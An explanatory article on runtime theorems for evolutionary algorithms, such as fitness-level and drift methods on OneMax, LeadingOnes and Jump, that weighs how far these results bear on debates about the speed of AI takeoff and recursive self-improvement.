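# What runtime theory of evolutionary algorithms implies for AI takeoff speed

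## What is a runtime theorem, and what is the dispute about takeoff speed?

Runtime theory is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies randomized search, in which a program looks for a good solution by making random changes and testing the results. Its theorems give the number of tests a search needs to find the best solution, as a function of the problem's size. The methods it studies most are evolutionary algorithms, which borrow mutation and selection from biology. Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) would go from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it, once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. The two subjects have separate literatures, but both deal with progress by repeated trial, in which each success becomes the starting point for the next attempt.

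### Search in a black box

The usual setting is black-box optimization, which *On the Expected Runtime and the Success Probability of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Wegener, 2000) describes as follows. An unknown function f scores every string of n bits, and the task is to find a string with the highest score. The algorithm can learn about f only by submitting a string and receiving its score. It can use only the earlier strings and their scores to choose the next string. Engineers face this situation when they can judge a design only by running or simulating an experiment.

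An evaluation is one test of one candidate. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) explains that theorists count evaluations instead of seconds because scoring a candidate usually takes far more computing time than any other step. The runtime is the number of evaluations until the algorithm first tests an optimal string. The algorithm generally cannot detect that it has found one, so theorists treat it as running forever. Because the search is random, the runtime varies from run to run, and most theorems concern its expected value, the average over all possible runs.

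An algorithm can have a long expected runtime even if it often finishes quickly. Suppose half of all runs finish within 1,000 evaluations and the other half take billions. The expected runtime is then enormous, but restarting the search every 1,000 evaluations would lead to success after about two attempts. For this reason, Wegener also studies the success probability, which is the chance of finding an optimum within a given number of steps.

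Some searches can lose a good solution after finding it. Elitist searches cannot: He and Zhou (2023), in *Drift Analysis with Fitness Levels for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms*, call an evolutionary algorithm elitist if its best score never falls from one step to the next. The simplest elitist algorithm is the (1+1) EA, whose name refers to one parent and one child. It has four lines:

1. Choose a string x of n bits at random and evaluate it.
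2. Copy x to make y, flipping each bit independently with probability 1/n.
3. Evaluate y. If f(y) ≥ f(x), replace x with y.
4. Go back to line 2.

One bit flips per step on average, but Lehre and Oliveto calculate that for long strings only about 37% of steps flip exactly one bit. About 18% flip two, and about 37% flip none and so waste an evaluation. Larger changes are rare, but none is impossible. Even in the worst case, where every bit must flip at once, the chance is 1/nⁿ per step. The (1+1) EA therefore finds the optimum of any function in at most about nⁿ evaluations on average, and there are "trap" functions on which it needs about that many. This guarantee is very weak, since for 5 bits it allows 3,125 evaluations although only 32 strings exist.

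### A run by hand

OneMax, the standard first example, scores a string by counting its ones. The optimum is the string of all ones. With n = 5, each bit flips with probability 1/5, and a run might go like this:

| Evaluation | Bits flipped | String tested | Ones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (random start) | 01001 | 2 | starting point |
| 2 | third | 01101 | 3 | accept |
| 3 | none | 01101 | 3 | no change |
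| 4 | first and second | 10101 | 3 | accept (a tie) |
| 5 | fifth | 10100 | 2 | reject |
| 6 | second | 11101 | 4 | accept |
| 7 | fourth | 11111 | 5 | optimum |

This run's runtime of 7 is lucky. Direct calculation gives an average of about 18 further evaluations from a string with two ones. As the run progresses, the chance that the next evaluation brings an improvement falls from about 35% at 01001 to about 8% at 11101, where the one remaining zero must flip while the four ones stay the same. This last step therefore takes about 12 evaluations on average.

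At this size the algorithm is no better than guessing. Averaged over all starting strings, it needs about 17 evaluations, while testing the 32 strings in random order without repeats takes an average of 16.5. The advantage appears only as n grows, so a trial at one small size would not show it. At 100 bits, Wegener's analysis of OneMax gives an expected runtime of at most about 1,410 evaluations, whereas testing strings in random order would take roughly 6 × 10²⁹.

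### Three test problems

Theorists describe such growth with asymptotic notation, which ignores constant factors. For large n, O(n²) means at most some constant times n², Ω(n²) means at least some constant times n², and Θ(n²) means both. The (1+1) EA takes Θ(n log n) expected evaluations on OneMax.

LeadingOnes counts only the ones before the first zero, so 11010 scores 2 where OneMax would give it 3. To improve the score, the search must flip the first zero and leave every bit before it unchanged. The expected runtime rises to Θ(n²), a result that *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) lists among the field's typical theorems.

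Jump_k is OneMax with a gap just before the optimum. Strings with more than n − k ones, but not all ones, score worse than everything else, and Wegener calls this set the hole. An elitist search climbs to n − k ones as it would on OneMax. It rejects every string in the hole, so it must then flip all k remaining zeros in a single step. In the 5-bit case with k = 2, a string with three ones has about a 2% chance per evaluation of making the jump, so the average wait is 49 evaluations. For a gap of this kind, Lehre and Oliveto bound the wait between nᵏ and e·nᵏ evaluations (e ≈ 2.72).

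Doubling the problem size from 100 to 200 bits multiplies the expected runtime by roughly 2.3 on OneMax, by 4 on LeadingOnes and by 8 on Jump_3.

### From experiments to proofs

Researchers had used evolutionary algorithms since the mid-1960s, mostly without such results. John Holland's schema theory, the best-known early framework, was meant to explain how the algorithms behave and gave no estimate of how long they take. Wegener, an algorithms researcher, complained that many papers on evolutionary algorithms were imprecise and made very general claims without proof. He gave this as one reason his field had ignored the subject. In the 1990s a group of theorists began to treat evolutionary algorithms like any other randomized algorithm and to prove bounds on their runtime.

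A linear function gives each bit a weight and adds up the weights of the ones. The early landmark was the proof in *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm* (Droste, Jansen and Wegener, 1998) that the (1+1) EA optimizes every linear function in O(n log n) expected evaluations. The paper also gave two functions on which the algorithm needs exponential time, one of degree two and one on which it is slow even though a single flip can always improve the string. Several other authors had not expected either result. The proof for linear functions was long and highly technical. Jun He and Xin Yao's *Drift analysis and average time complexity of evolutionary algorithms* (2001) introduced drift analysis to the field, which bounds the runtime from the average progress per step. According to *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011), this made a much simpler proof possible. The field's other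 main tool is Wegener's fitness-level method, which adds up the waiting times between successive levels of quality.

A benchmark shows how an algorithm did on the instances someone tried, and Lehre and Oliveto note that it is hard to tell from such successes on which other problems the algorithm will do well or badly. A runtime theorem covers every problem size, including sizes too large for anyone to run, but only for the algorithm and class of problems it names, which are often artificial. Theorists have extended the proof methods to populations, noisy scores and classical problems such as shortest paths. In *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), language models propose runtime bounds and prove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

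### Good's argument and the speed of takeoff

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In an extract reprinted in *Technological Singularity*, he called the machine the last invention that people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but his argument still frames the debate. The philosopher Toby Ord observes that the argument depends on repetition, with one AI system building a second, which builds a third, each better at AI research than the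 last. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one cycle the generation time.

Writers on takeoff measure its speed in several ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose categories AI Impacts summarizes, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff could easily be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, and output that doubles in a year would be a drastic change under either label. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, measures the time from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can automate all of them.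 AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines takeoff as the period from a superhuman coder to wildly superhuman capabilities. This definition is the closest to Good's idea because it starts when machines can do much of the research.

People who agree that AI will speed up AI research can still disagree about what happens next. *Superintelligence 6* sets out Bostrom's simple equation, in which the rate of improvement equals optimization power (the effort going into making a system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to make it smarter). Better AI adds to the effort, but the remaining improvements may become harder to find, which Ord calls "fishing-out". A second effect, "stepping-on-toes", also slows progress, because twice as many researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work and produce less than twice as much.

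An example with invented numbers shows how progress can either speed up or slow down. Suppose an AI system takes twelve months to produce a successor that does research 1.5 times as fast, and every later generation brings the same gain in speed. If each new generation requires 1.3 times as much work as the one before, the next two take 10.4 and 9.0 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If each requires twice as much work as the one before, the next two take 16 and 21 months, and progress slows. Every machine in the second case is still better at research than its predecessor, as Good supposed, but there is no intelligence explosion.

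Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*: diminishing returns or a bottleneck could stop the explosion even if AI fully automated the research. In their model, acceleration would sustain itself without any growth in human labor or training compute if each one-unit rise in an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they see evidence that it has been rising. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that the resources needed to check that a change is an improvement could also slow progress, and that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next generation arrive sooner.

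### An analogy to check

Much of this research resembles the (1+1) EA. Someone, or an AI system, proposes a change to a model's code or training procedure, tests the changed version, and keeps the change if the result is better. AI-driven program searches such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve already automate a similar loop. If the two loops were similar enough, a runtime theorem would bound the number of experiments that AI needs to improve itself to a given level. Neither the runtime theorists nor the writers on takeoff discussed above draw that conclusion. It rests on an analogy and holds only to the extent that the parts of the two loops match.

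Several of the theorem's assumptions may not hold for AI research. The (1+1) EA changes bits at random, while a language model proposing a change to a training program draws on what it knows about programs. A string's score is exact, but a benchmark score can be noisy or measure the wrong thing. AI research may also have no best possible solution that ends the search, as the string of all ones does. Finally, converting a bound on evaluations into a bound on months requires knowing how long each evaluation takes and how many can run at once.

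The rules of the search may also change as it goes on. He and Zhou assume that the chance of moving from one given state to another is the same at every step. The (1+1) EA meets that condition. For example, it has the same 8% chance of turning the string 11101 into 11111 at the tenth step as at the millionth. In Good's loop, the machines that the search produces also carry out the search, and an explosion depends on later machines having better odds or faster trials than earlier ones.

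## How do fitness levels and drift turn a chance of improvement into a time?

If each try has a one in twelve chance of success, as in the last step of the five-bit run, the first success takes twelve tries on average. The fitness-level method and drift analysis extend this rule to a whole search, where the chance of success changes from one improvement to the next.

### Adding up the waits

Wegener's fitness-level method sorts the strings into levels 1 to m. Every string on a higher level scores better than every string on a lower one, and level m holds the optima. For each level k below the top, the analyst finds a number p_k such that the next evaluation has at least that chance of taking the search to a higher level, whichever string on level k it currently holds. Then, for an elitist search,

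expected runtime ≤ 1/p_1 + 1/p_2 + … + 1/p_(m−1).

The formula leaves out the single evaluation of the starting string. Kötzing (2024), in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, proves it in three steps:

1. While the search is on level k, every evaluation has a chance of at least p_k of ending the stay. The stay therefore lasts at most 1/p_k evaluations on average.
2. An elitist search never goes back down. It enters each level at most once, so its evaluations on level k form a single unbroken stretch.
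3. The runtime is the total length of these stretches. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected runtime is at most the sum of all the 1/p_k.

Only step 2 uses elitism, but the bound can fail without it. For example, a search with three levels might have a 1/10 chance per evaluation of moving from level 1 to level 2, and the same chance of moving from level 2 to level 3. The formula gives an expected runtime of 20 evaluations, which is correct if the search never falls back. If the search also has a 3/10 chance per evaluation of dropping from level 2 to level 1, it has to leave level 1 four times on average, and the expected runtime rises to 50 evaluations.

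Kötzing allows the chance of success to depend on the time and on everything that has happened so far, provided that it never falls below p_k. He and Zhou make the stronger assumption that the probabilities are constant. Kötzing's theorem can therefore still apply to a search that gets better at searching. If the values of p_k do not reflect the improvement, the bound remains true but may be much too high.

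### OneMax and LeadingOnes at 100 bits

On OneMax, level k contains the strings with k ones. The search improves if it flips exactly one of the n − k zeros and leaves every other bit alone. The chance of this is (n − k) · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least (n − k)/(e·n). The waits therefore add up to at most

e·n · (1/n + … + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = e·n·H_n,

where H_n, the n-th harmonic number, stands for the sum in brackets. For 100 bits, H_n is about 5.19 and the bound is the 1,410 evaluations mentioned earlier. The last ten bits account for about 800 of these, and the very last bit for 272. The first fifty bits together account for only 187.

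*Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (Doerr and Kötzing, 2021) traces two decades of increasingly precise results on this problem, ending with a formula by Hwang and colleagues that puts the true average for 100 bits at about 1,070. More than half of the gap between 1,070 and 1,410 arises because a random starting string already has about fifty ones. Most of the rest comes from steps that gain two or more ones at once.

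The gap between the bound and the exact average is much larger for LeadingOnes. On level k, the chance of flipping the first zero and keeping the k ones before it is (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)ᵏ. The simplest proof replaces this with 1/(e·n), which is a lower bound at every level. With n levels, this gives an upper bound of e·n² on the average time, or about 27,200 evaluations for 100 bits, while the exact average is about 8,570.

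Part of this gap comes from treating every level as if it were as hard as the final level. With the exact chance for each level, the sum of the waits falls to about 17,150. The remaining factor of two comes from levels that the search skips. The bits after the first zero have had no effect on the score, so each is still equally likely to be a one or a zero. When the search flips the first zero, there is a 1/2 chance that the next bit is already a one, in which case the search passes over a level without waiting there. Doerr and Kötzing prove that the search skips each level with a chance of exactly 1/2, so the exact value is half of that sum.

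### Proving that a search is slow

Showing that a search is slow requires a lower bound on its runtime, not an upper bound. By analogy, any argument from these theorems that AI progress must stall would also need a lower bound. Lower bounds are harder to prove because the analyst has to rule out lucky jumps over many fitness levels.

Wegener's lower bound counts only the wait on the starting level, because the first improvement could lead straight to the optimum. For LeadingOnes with 100 bits, the bound is about 101 evaluations, but the true figure is about 8,570.

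Dirk Sudholt's *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) improved on this with a number called the viscosity, χ, which limits how readily a search skips levels. When the search jumps from a lower level to level j or beyond, it must land exactly on level j with a chance of at least χ, for every choice of the two levels. The expected runtime is then at least χ times the sum of the waits from the starting level upward. For this bound, each p_k must be an upper limit on the chance of leaving level k, whereas the upper bound needed a lower limit. On LeadingOnes χ is 1/2, and the result is within 1% of the true runtime. Because the same χ applies to every level, a single level that the search usually skips makes χ small and weakens the whole bound.

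Doerr and Kötzing replaced this constant with a separate visit probability v_k for each level, the chance that the search ever stops there. The average time spent on level k is the chance of visiting it times the average stay, so

expected runtime ≥ v_1/p_1 + v_2/p_2 + … + v_(m−1)/p_(m−1),

if v_k is never too high and p_k never too low. With exact values, and with equal odds for all strings on a level, the sum is the exact runtime. On OneMax their estimates show that the search skips the level with 99 ones less than 3% of the time and the level with 90 ones at most 24% of the time. It rarely skips the levels where it waits longest. The resulting lower bound differs from the upper bound by only a few times n evaluations, while both grow like e·n·ln n.

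These methods can still fail badly if a search regularly passes over many levels at once. He and Zhou demonstrate this with a function called TwoMax1, which has one optimum at the string of all ones and another at the string of all zeros. For 10 bits its scores are:

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

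A search that starts with four ones can climb either slope. If it moves left, it reaches a string with a single one, which scores 4. Flipping that bit raises the score directly to 10, skipping scores 5 to 9, which are all on the other slope. To reach a score of 9, it would have to flip eight particular bits at once. The viscosity for n bits is therefore at most of order n³⁻ⁿ, and Sudholt's sum is almost entirely the wait on the starting level. For 100 bits, this gives a lower bound of at most about 6 evaluations. The true runtime is roughly a thousand evaluations, because either slope is much like the second half of OneMax.

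Doerr and Kötzing's method also gives only a constant here, because their recipe for estimating v_k uses the worst case over all strings on lower levels, including strings on the wrong slope. With the true visit probabilities, their formula would give the right order of growth.

He and Zhou avoid the problem by working down from the top level. Let d_k be the estimated time remaining from level k, with d_m = 0, and let r_kj be the chance that a step which leaves level k lands on level j. Then

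d_k = 1/p_k + (the sum of r_kj · d_j over all higher levels j).

The expected time from level k is the expected wait to leave it plus the expected time remaining from the level where the search lands. If the odds differ between strings on the same level, the smallest value of the right-hand side gives a lower bound and the largest gives an upper bound. He and Zhou prove that these are the tightest bounds obtainable from the transition probabilities if every string on a level counts as equally far from the goal. On TwoMax1, their lower bound has the correct order, n ln n.

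This precision makes the calculation difficult, because the full formula has a separate term for every route through the levels. He, Chong and Yao (2025), in *Estimation of Hitting Time by Hitting Probability for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms*, simplify it by treating each coefficient as the probability that a search starting on level k ever lands on level j. Unlike v_j, this probability depends on where the search starts, so a slope that the search has not taken no longer spoils the estimate. Their proof again requires that an elitist search cannot return to a level it has left.

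### Dividing distance by progress

The fitness-level method requires knowing the chance of leaving each level. Drift analysis requires only the average progress and allows setbacks. Kötzing introduces it with a lottery winner who has a million dollars and spends 10,000 a day on average. The money lasts 100 days on average, even if the winner gains money on some days and one day's spending depends on the day before.

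The additive drift theorem makes this exact. Let X_t be the distance from the goal after t steps, where the distance is never negative and is zero only at the goal. If the expected decrease is at least δ at every step before the search arrives, then

expected time ≤ (starting distance)/δ.

*Drift Analysis* (Lengler, 2018) gives an elementary proof of the theorem. Each step of the search before it reaches the goal lowers the distance by at least δ on average, so the total expected decrease is at least δ times the expected number of steps. The distance never goes below zero, so this total cannot exceed the starting distance. The expected number of steps is therefore at most the starting distance divided by δ. Lengler notes that versions of the theorem go back at least to 1976, long before He and Yao brought it to evolutionary algorithms.

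The formula can fail if distances can be negative. Kötzing considers a process at distance 1 that stays there with probability 1 − 1/n at each step and otherwise jumps to −n + 1. The average progress is 1 per step, so the formula would give an expected time of one step, but the process takes n steps on average to move. For a lower bound, the drift must be at most δ, and the average step size must be bounded. The expected time is then at least the starting distance divided by δ.

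Progress usually slows as a search nears its goal, and a single δ then has to describe the slowest part. The multiplicative drift theorem covers the common case in which progress is proportional to the remaining distance. If the smallest nonzero distance is 1 and the expected decrease from distance s is always at least δ·s, then

expected time ≤ (1 + ln(starting distance))/δ.

OneMax fits this pattern, with the number of zeros as the distance. When s zeros are left, the chance of flipping one of them and nothing else is at least s/(e·n). The (1+1) EA rejects any string with fewer ones, so no step can increase the distance. The drift is therefore at least s/(e·n), which gives δ = 1/(e·n) and an expected runtime of at most e·n·(1 + ln n). For 100 bits this bound is about 1,520 evaluations, slightly looser than the 1,410 from fitness levels, but the proof takes only a few lines.

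The theorem also limits how often a run takes much longer than average. For any r > 0, the chance of needing more than (r + ln(starting distance))/δ steps is at most about e⁻ʳ. On OneMax with 100 bits, fewer than one run in twenty takes more than about 2,070 evaluations. Additive drift gives no such guarantee without extra conditions. Lengler describes a gambler who starts with one dollar, bets a dollar per game, and loses each game with probability 1/2 + 1/n. The gambler goes broke after n/2 games on average, but within 27 games at least 70% of the time, however large n is.

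Recent work still combines multiplicative drift with elitism. In *Analysis of the (1+1)-EA-ES-Bilevel*, Kötzing and Sander (2026) study problems with both yes-or-no choices and adjustable numbers. Their algorithm flips some of the choices, spends a fixed number of evaluations adjusting the numbers to fit them, and then decides whether to keep the result. A candidate's score is unreliable because the adjustment sometimes falls short. Since selection is elitist, a failed adjustment cannot increase the distance used in the drift argument. They therefore only need to show that adjustments succeed often enough for the multiplicative drift theorem to bound the number of flips to try. Multiplying that bound by the evaluations per adjustment bounds the total runtime.

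### Choosing the distance

The analyst chooses how to measure distance, and that choice can determine whether the theorems give a good bound. In the three-level search that sometimes falls back, the obvious measure is the number of levels still to climb, which is 2 from level 1 and 1 from level 2. But the expected progress from level 2 is 1/10 − 3/10, or −0.2. By this measure the search moves away from its goal on average when it is at level 2, so the additive theorem cannot give an upper bound. If the analyst instead sets the distance to 50 from level 1 and 40 from level 2, the expected progress from level 1 is 1/10 of 10, which is 1. From level 2 it is 1/10 of 40 minus 3/10 of 10, which is also 1. The theorem then gives the correct expected time from level 1, which is 50/1, or 50.

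The numbers 50 and 40 are the expected times remaining from each level. Kötzing shows that whenever the transition probabilities stay constant, using the expected remaining time as the distance gives a drift of exactly 1. This distance is useless in practice, because anyone who already knew it would not need the theorem. The skill is in finding a simpler measure that behaves almost as well, and Lengler writes that this choice often contains the key insight of a runtime proof.

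A search's own score can be a poor measure of its distance from the optimum. BinVal reads a bit string as a binary number, so each bit is worth twice as much as the next. Lengler analyzes a search on BinVal that flips exactly one random bit per step. If distance is the gap between the current score and the best one, the multiplicative drift theorem gives a bound of order n², about 7,000 evaluations for 100 bits. If distance is the number of wrong bits, the same theorem gives n·ln n + n, or about 560. The first bound is looser because the gap in score can drop from an enormous value to zero in one step, when the last wrong bit is a valuable one.

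Counting wrong bits does not always work either. Suppose the (1+1) EA is maximizing BinVal and only the most valuable bit is still wrong. It accepts any step that fixes this bit, no matter how many less valuable bits the step makes wrong. On average, such a step makes almost one other bit wrong, so the expected fall in the number of wrong bits is only 1/n² per step. Using this figure as the guaranteed rate of progress for every string gives a bound no better than order n² log n.

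Kötzing presents a proof for linear functions in which each wrong bit adds between 1 and 2 to the distance, with more valuable bits adding more. Fixing the most valuable bit then reduces the distance by almost 2, while other bits flipped in the same step add back about 1.5 on average, so the search makes clear progress. The resulting bound on the runtime is about 4e·n·ln n when all the weights differ. Carsten Witt later reduced the factor 4e to e, which is the best possible factor.

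Measures of AI progress may raise the same difficulty. Two forecasters with the same record of progress could estimate very different times to a superhuman researcher if one measures the remaining distance in benchmark points and the other measures it in research effort.

### Drift away from the goal

A search may take exponentially long if, on a well-chosen measure of progress, it moves away from the goal on average. The negative drift theorem applies when the search must cross a stretch where it moves backward on average by at least a fixed amount per step, and long jumps are exponentially rare. The time to cross is then exponential in the length of the stretch, except with exponentially small probability.

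Kötzing also gives a version for steps of limited size. If the goal is n units away, every step is shorter than c, and the average step is at least ε away from it, then the chance of reaching the goal within s steps is at most s·exp(−nε/(2c²)). Suppose a process starts 1,000 units from its goal and moves one unit at a time, forward 40% of the time and backward 60%. Its chance of reaching the goal within a trillion steps is below one in 10³⁰.

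The condition on long jumps is needed because a single jump could otherwise cross the whole stretch. The stretch must also be long, because a search can drift backward over a short one and still finish quickly. The three-level search drifts backward from level 2 on the obvious measure, yet it finishes in 50 evaluations. An elitist search can also have negative drift, because it can move away from the best string without its score ever falling, as happens on trap functions.

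### Progress that speeds up near the goal

The variable drift theorem includes both additive and multiplicative drift. Let h(s) be a guaranteed rate of progress at distance s. If h never decreases as the distance grows, then

expected time ≤ s_min/h(s_min) + ∫ (1/h(s)) ds,

where s_min is the smallest nonzero distance and the integral runs from s_min to the starting distance. The integral works like a travel time: it adds up short stretches of road, each divided by the speed on that stretch. A constant h gives the additive theorem, and an h proportional to s gives the multiplicative one.

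On LeadingOnes, allowing the speed to vary gives a more accurate estimate. Each improvement gains about two levels on average because of the free bits. Using the slowest speed for the whole run, Kötzing's calculation gives (e/2)·n², or about 13,600 evaluations for 100 bits. Using the changing speed, it gives ((e − 1)/2)·n², or about 8,590, which is almost exactly the true value.

The condition on h means that the guaranteed progress must not rise as the goal gets nearer. Lengler remarks that most searches satisfy it, because progress typically becomes harder close to an optimum. Without it the formula can be badly wrong. For example, a search might start at distance 100 and at each step have a 1/100 chance of jumping straight to the goal, otherwise staying where it is. From any shorter distance, it would reach the goal in one step. Its expected progress per step is then 1 at distance 100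 and s at every shorter distance s. If we ignore the condition, the formula gives fewer than 6 steps, but the true average is 100, because the search never visits the shorter distances where its expected progress is higher.

When progress speeds up, an analyst has to choose a lower h that satisfies the condition to apply the theorem correctly. At each distance, h can be no higher than the slowest progress at that distance or any greater one. The resulting bound is valid, but it doesn't reflect the acceleration.

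Lengler regards the fitness level method as a special case of variable drift, but Kötzing points out that it has no such restriction, so p_k may rise and fall from level to level in any pattern. One of his examples is a rumor spreading among n people, starting with one who knows it. Each round picks one of the n people at random. If that person has not heard the rumor, they call someone else at random and learn it if the other person knows it. If they have already heard it, nothing happens. With 100 people, the chance that a round informs someone new is 1% when only one person knows the rumor, about 25% when half do, and 1% again when only one person has yet to hear it. Adding up the expected waits gives 1,025 rounds, which is exact because the number of informed people grows by one at a time. The additive drift theorem must use the slowest rate throughout and gives 9,900. The variable drift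 theorem does no better, because progress is at its slowest when the distance is greatest.

An intelligence explosion would resemble the first half of this process, with each advance making the next one come sooner. None of these papers discusses AI, so the comparison is an inference from the conditions of their theorems. A forecaster who put accelerating progress into the variable drift formula would break its condition and could predict a takeoff that is much too fast. Using a lower h that meets the condition would leave out the acceleration that is in dispute. The fitness-level bound can include the acceleration, and so can a separate theorem on multiplicative up-drift, which covers processes whose progress grows in proportion to what they have already gained. But to use fitness levels, the forecaster would need a minimum chance of improvement for every level, including levels of ability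 that no AI system has yet reached.

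## Which features of a problem make elitist search fast, slow or hopeless?

The chance of leaving each fitness level depends on how the score changes with partial progress. The table gives the (1+1) EA's expected runtime, ignoring lower-order terms, on five kinds of problem, from easiest to hardest.

| Structure | Example | Evaluations for n bits | For 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change helps by itself | OneMax and other linear functions | e·n·ln n | about 1,250 |
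| Changes help only in a fixed order | LeadingOnes | 0.86·n² | about 8,600 |
| Three changes must come at once | Jump_3 | up to e·n³ | 2.7 million |
| No guidance | needle function | at least about 2ⁿ/2 | 6 × 10²⁹ |
| Misleading guidance | trap function | order nⁿ | around 10²⁰⁰ |

These theorems are about search on bit strings. The comparisons with AI research after each case are interpretations that do not appear in the runtime papers.

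### Independent and ordered improvements

On a linear function, each bit counts independently of the others. *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA* (Witt, 2011) proved that the (1+1) EA takes e·n·ln n evaluations, plus at most a constant times n, on every such function. The very unequal weights of BinVal therefore make little difference to the runtime.

Witt also varied the mutation rate. If each bit flips with probability c/n, the time becomes (e^c/c)·n·ln n, which is lowest at the standard setting of c = 1. Doubling the rate requires 36% more evaluations, and tripling it requires about 2.5 times as many. AI research would have this forgiving structure if it consisted of many separate fixes, such as changes to training data or code, that each helped regardless of the others.

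On LeadingOnes, the same n changes are needed, but each counts only once all the earlier ones are in place. The search takes about eight times as long as on OneMax at 100 bits and about fifty times as long at 1,000. A better mutation rate saves little time. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) reports that the best fixed rate lowers the time from 0.86·n² to 0.77·n², and that choosing the best rate at every stage lowers it to 0.68·n². The analogue in AI development would be a chain of advances in which each has no value until the previous one is in place.

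### Gaps, needles and traps

On Jump_k, the last k changes help only if they all happen in the same step. With 100 bits and a gap of three, the (1+1) EA reaches 97 ones in roughly 600 evaluations. After that, the chance that an evaluation flips the three remaining zeros and nothing else is (1/100)³ · (99/100)⁹⁷. Crossing the gap therefore takes about 2.65 million evaluations on average, so the search spends more than 99.9% of its time stuck at 97 ones. Crossing a gap of four would take about 260 million. In AI research, a gap would be an advance that needs several new components together, none of which improves results without the others.

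The needle function gives one string a score of 1 and every other string a score of 0. Lengler and Steger (2016) point out in *Drift Analysis and Evolutionary Algorithms Revisited* that any algorithm needs exponential time on it. A failed test rules out only the string tested. The analogue in AI would be an ability that no benchmark detects until it is complete.

On a trap function, following higher scores leads the search away from the optimum, so the (1+1) EA does far worse than random guessing. A benchmark would be a trap if raising the score on it took researchers further from the ability they wanted.

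### Ways across a gap

The simplest remedy for a gap is to flip more bits. Doerr and colleagues proved that k/n is close to the best mutation rate on Jump_k and that it lowers the time from about e·nᵏ to about (e·n/k)ᵏ. In the example with 100 bits and a gap of three, the wait falls from 2.65 million to about 710,000 evaluations. For a gap of eight in a long string, the search becomes about 15,000 times faster. However, choosing this rate requires knowing the width of the gap, and a rate that is off by even a small constant factor slows the search by a factor exponential in k.

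Heavy-tailed mutation does not require knowing k. Before each step, the algorithm draws a number a between 1 and n/2, with probability proportional to a^(−β), and then flips each bit with probability a/n. Most steps remain small, but large ones become much more common. Doerr and colleagues proved that for β between 1 and 3, the time on Jump_k is at most order k^(β−0.5) times the best possible time for a fixed rate. With β = 1.5, the gap of three takes about 1.7 million evaluations. In their experiments with a gap of eight, this method was at least 2,000 times as fast as the standard rate at every length they tried, from 20 to 150 bits. It also lowers the worst-case time over all functions with a single optimum from order nⁿ to order n^β·2ⁿ. A laboratory would do something similar by testing small changes in most of its experiments and radical ones in a few.

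Rules that adjust the number of flipped bits during the run can fail on a gap. *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments on Jump_k with 50 bits and a gap of two. The adaptive rules flipped fewer bits when progress stopped and settled on one at a time, which can never cross the gap. A synthesized program that modeled the problem predicted, correctly, that only two-bit flips would help. If AI researchers can predict which components must change together, their chance of crossing a gap could be much better than the theorems for random mutation suggest.

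Crossover, which builds a new string from two parents, is another way to cross the gap. Suppose two parents each have k zeros, with no zero in the same place. Uniform crossover takes each bit from either parent at random, so it produces all ones if it picks the one in all 2k places where the parents differ. The probability of this is 4⁻ᵏ, or 1 in 64 for a gap of three.

Such parents are hard to obtain because related strings tend to have their zeros in the same places. The first proof that crossover helps on Jump_k, by Jansen and Wegener in 2002, covered only algorithms that used crossover with a probability of at most order 1/(kn). For realistic crossover rates, the best runtime bound remained about n^(k−1), only n times better than mutation alone.

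In *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k*, Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024) partly closed this gap in the theory. Their algorithm keeps a population of μ strings, with μ at least of order k·n, and uses crossover with probability p_c, which is at most of order 1/k. Each crossover produces several children, and only the best of them competes for a place in the population. For a gap size k much smaller than √n, they proved a runtime bound of O(μn·log k + 4ᵏ/p_c). They showed that the population approaches the greatest possible diversity, so a constant fraction of crossovers combine parents with no zeros in common.

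In *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, Opris and Antipov (2026) instead changed how parents are chosen. If the algorithm regularly crosses the two most different strings in a large enough population, the expected time is O(k·4ᵏ·n·log n). Mutation occasionally creates a pair further apart than any before. Crossover then creates more pairs at that distance, so the population is unlikely to lose them by chance. Earlier proofs had treated crossover as neutral or harmful to diversity.

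The next table compares the methods for 100 bits and a gap of five. The crossover figures omit unknown constant factors, so they indicate only a rough order of magnitude.

| Method | Main term | n = 100, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation at rate 1/n | e·nᵏ | 27 billion |
| Mutation at rate k/n | (e·n/k)ᵏ | 475 million |
| Crossover of random parents | n^(k−1) | 100 million |
| Crossover of the most distant parents | k·4ᵏ·n·log n | 3 million |
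| Crossover with competing children | μn·log k + 4ᵏ/p_c, with μ = kn and p_c = 1/k | 100,000 |

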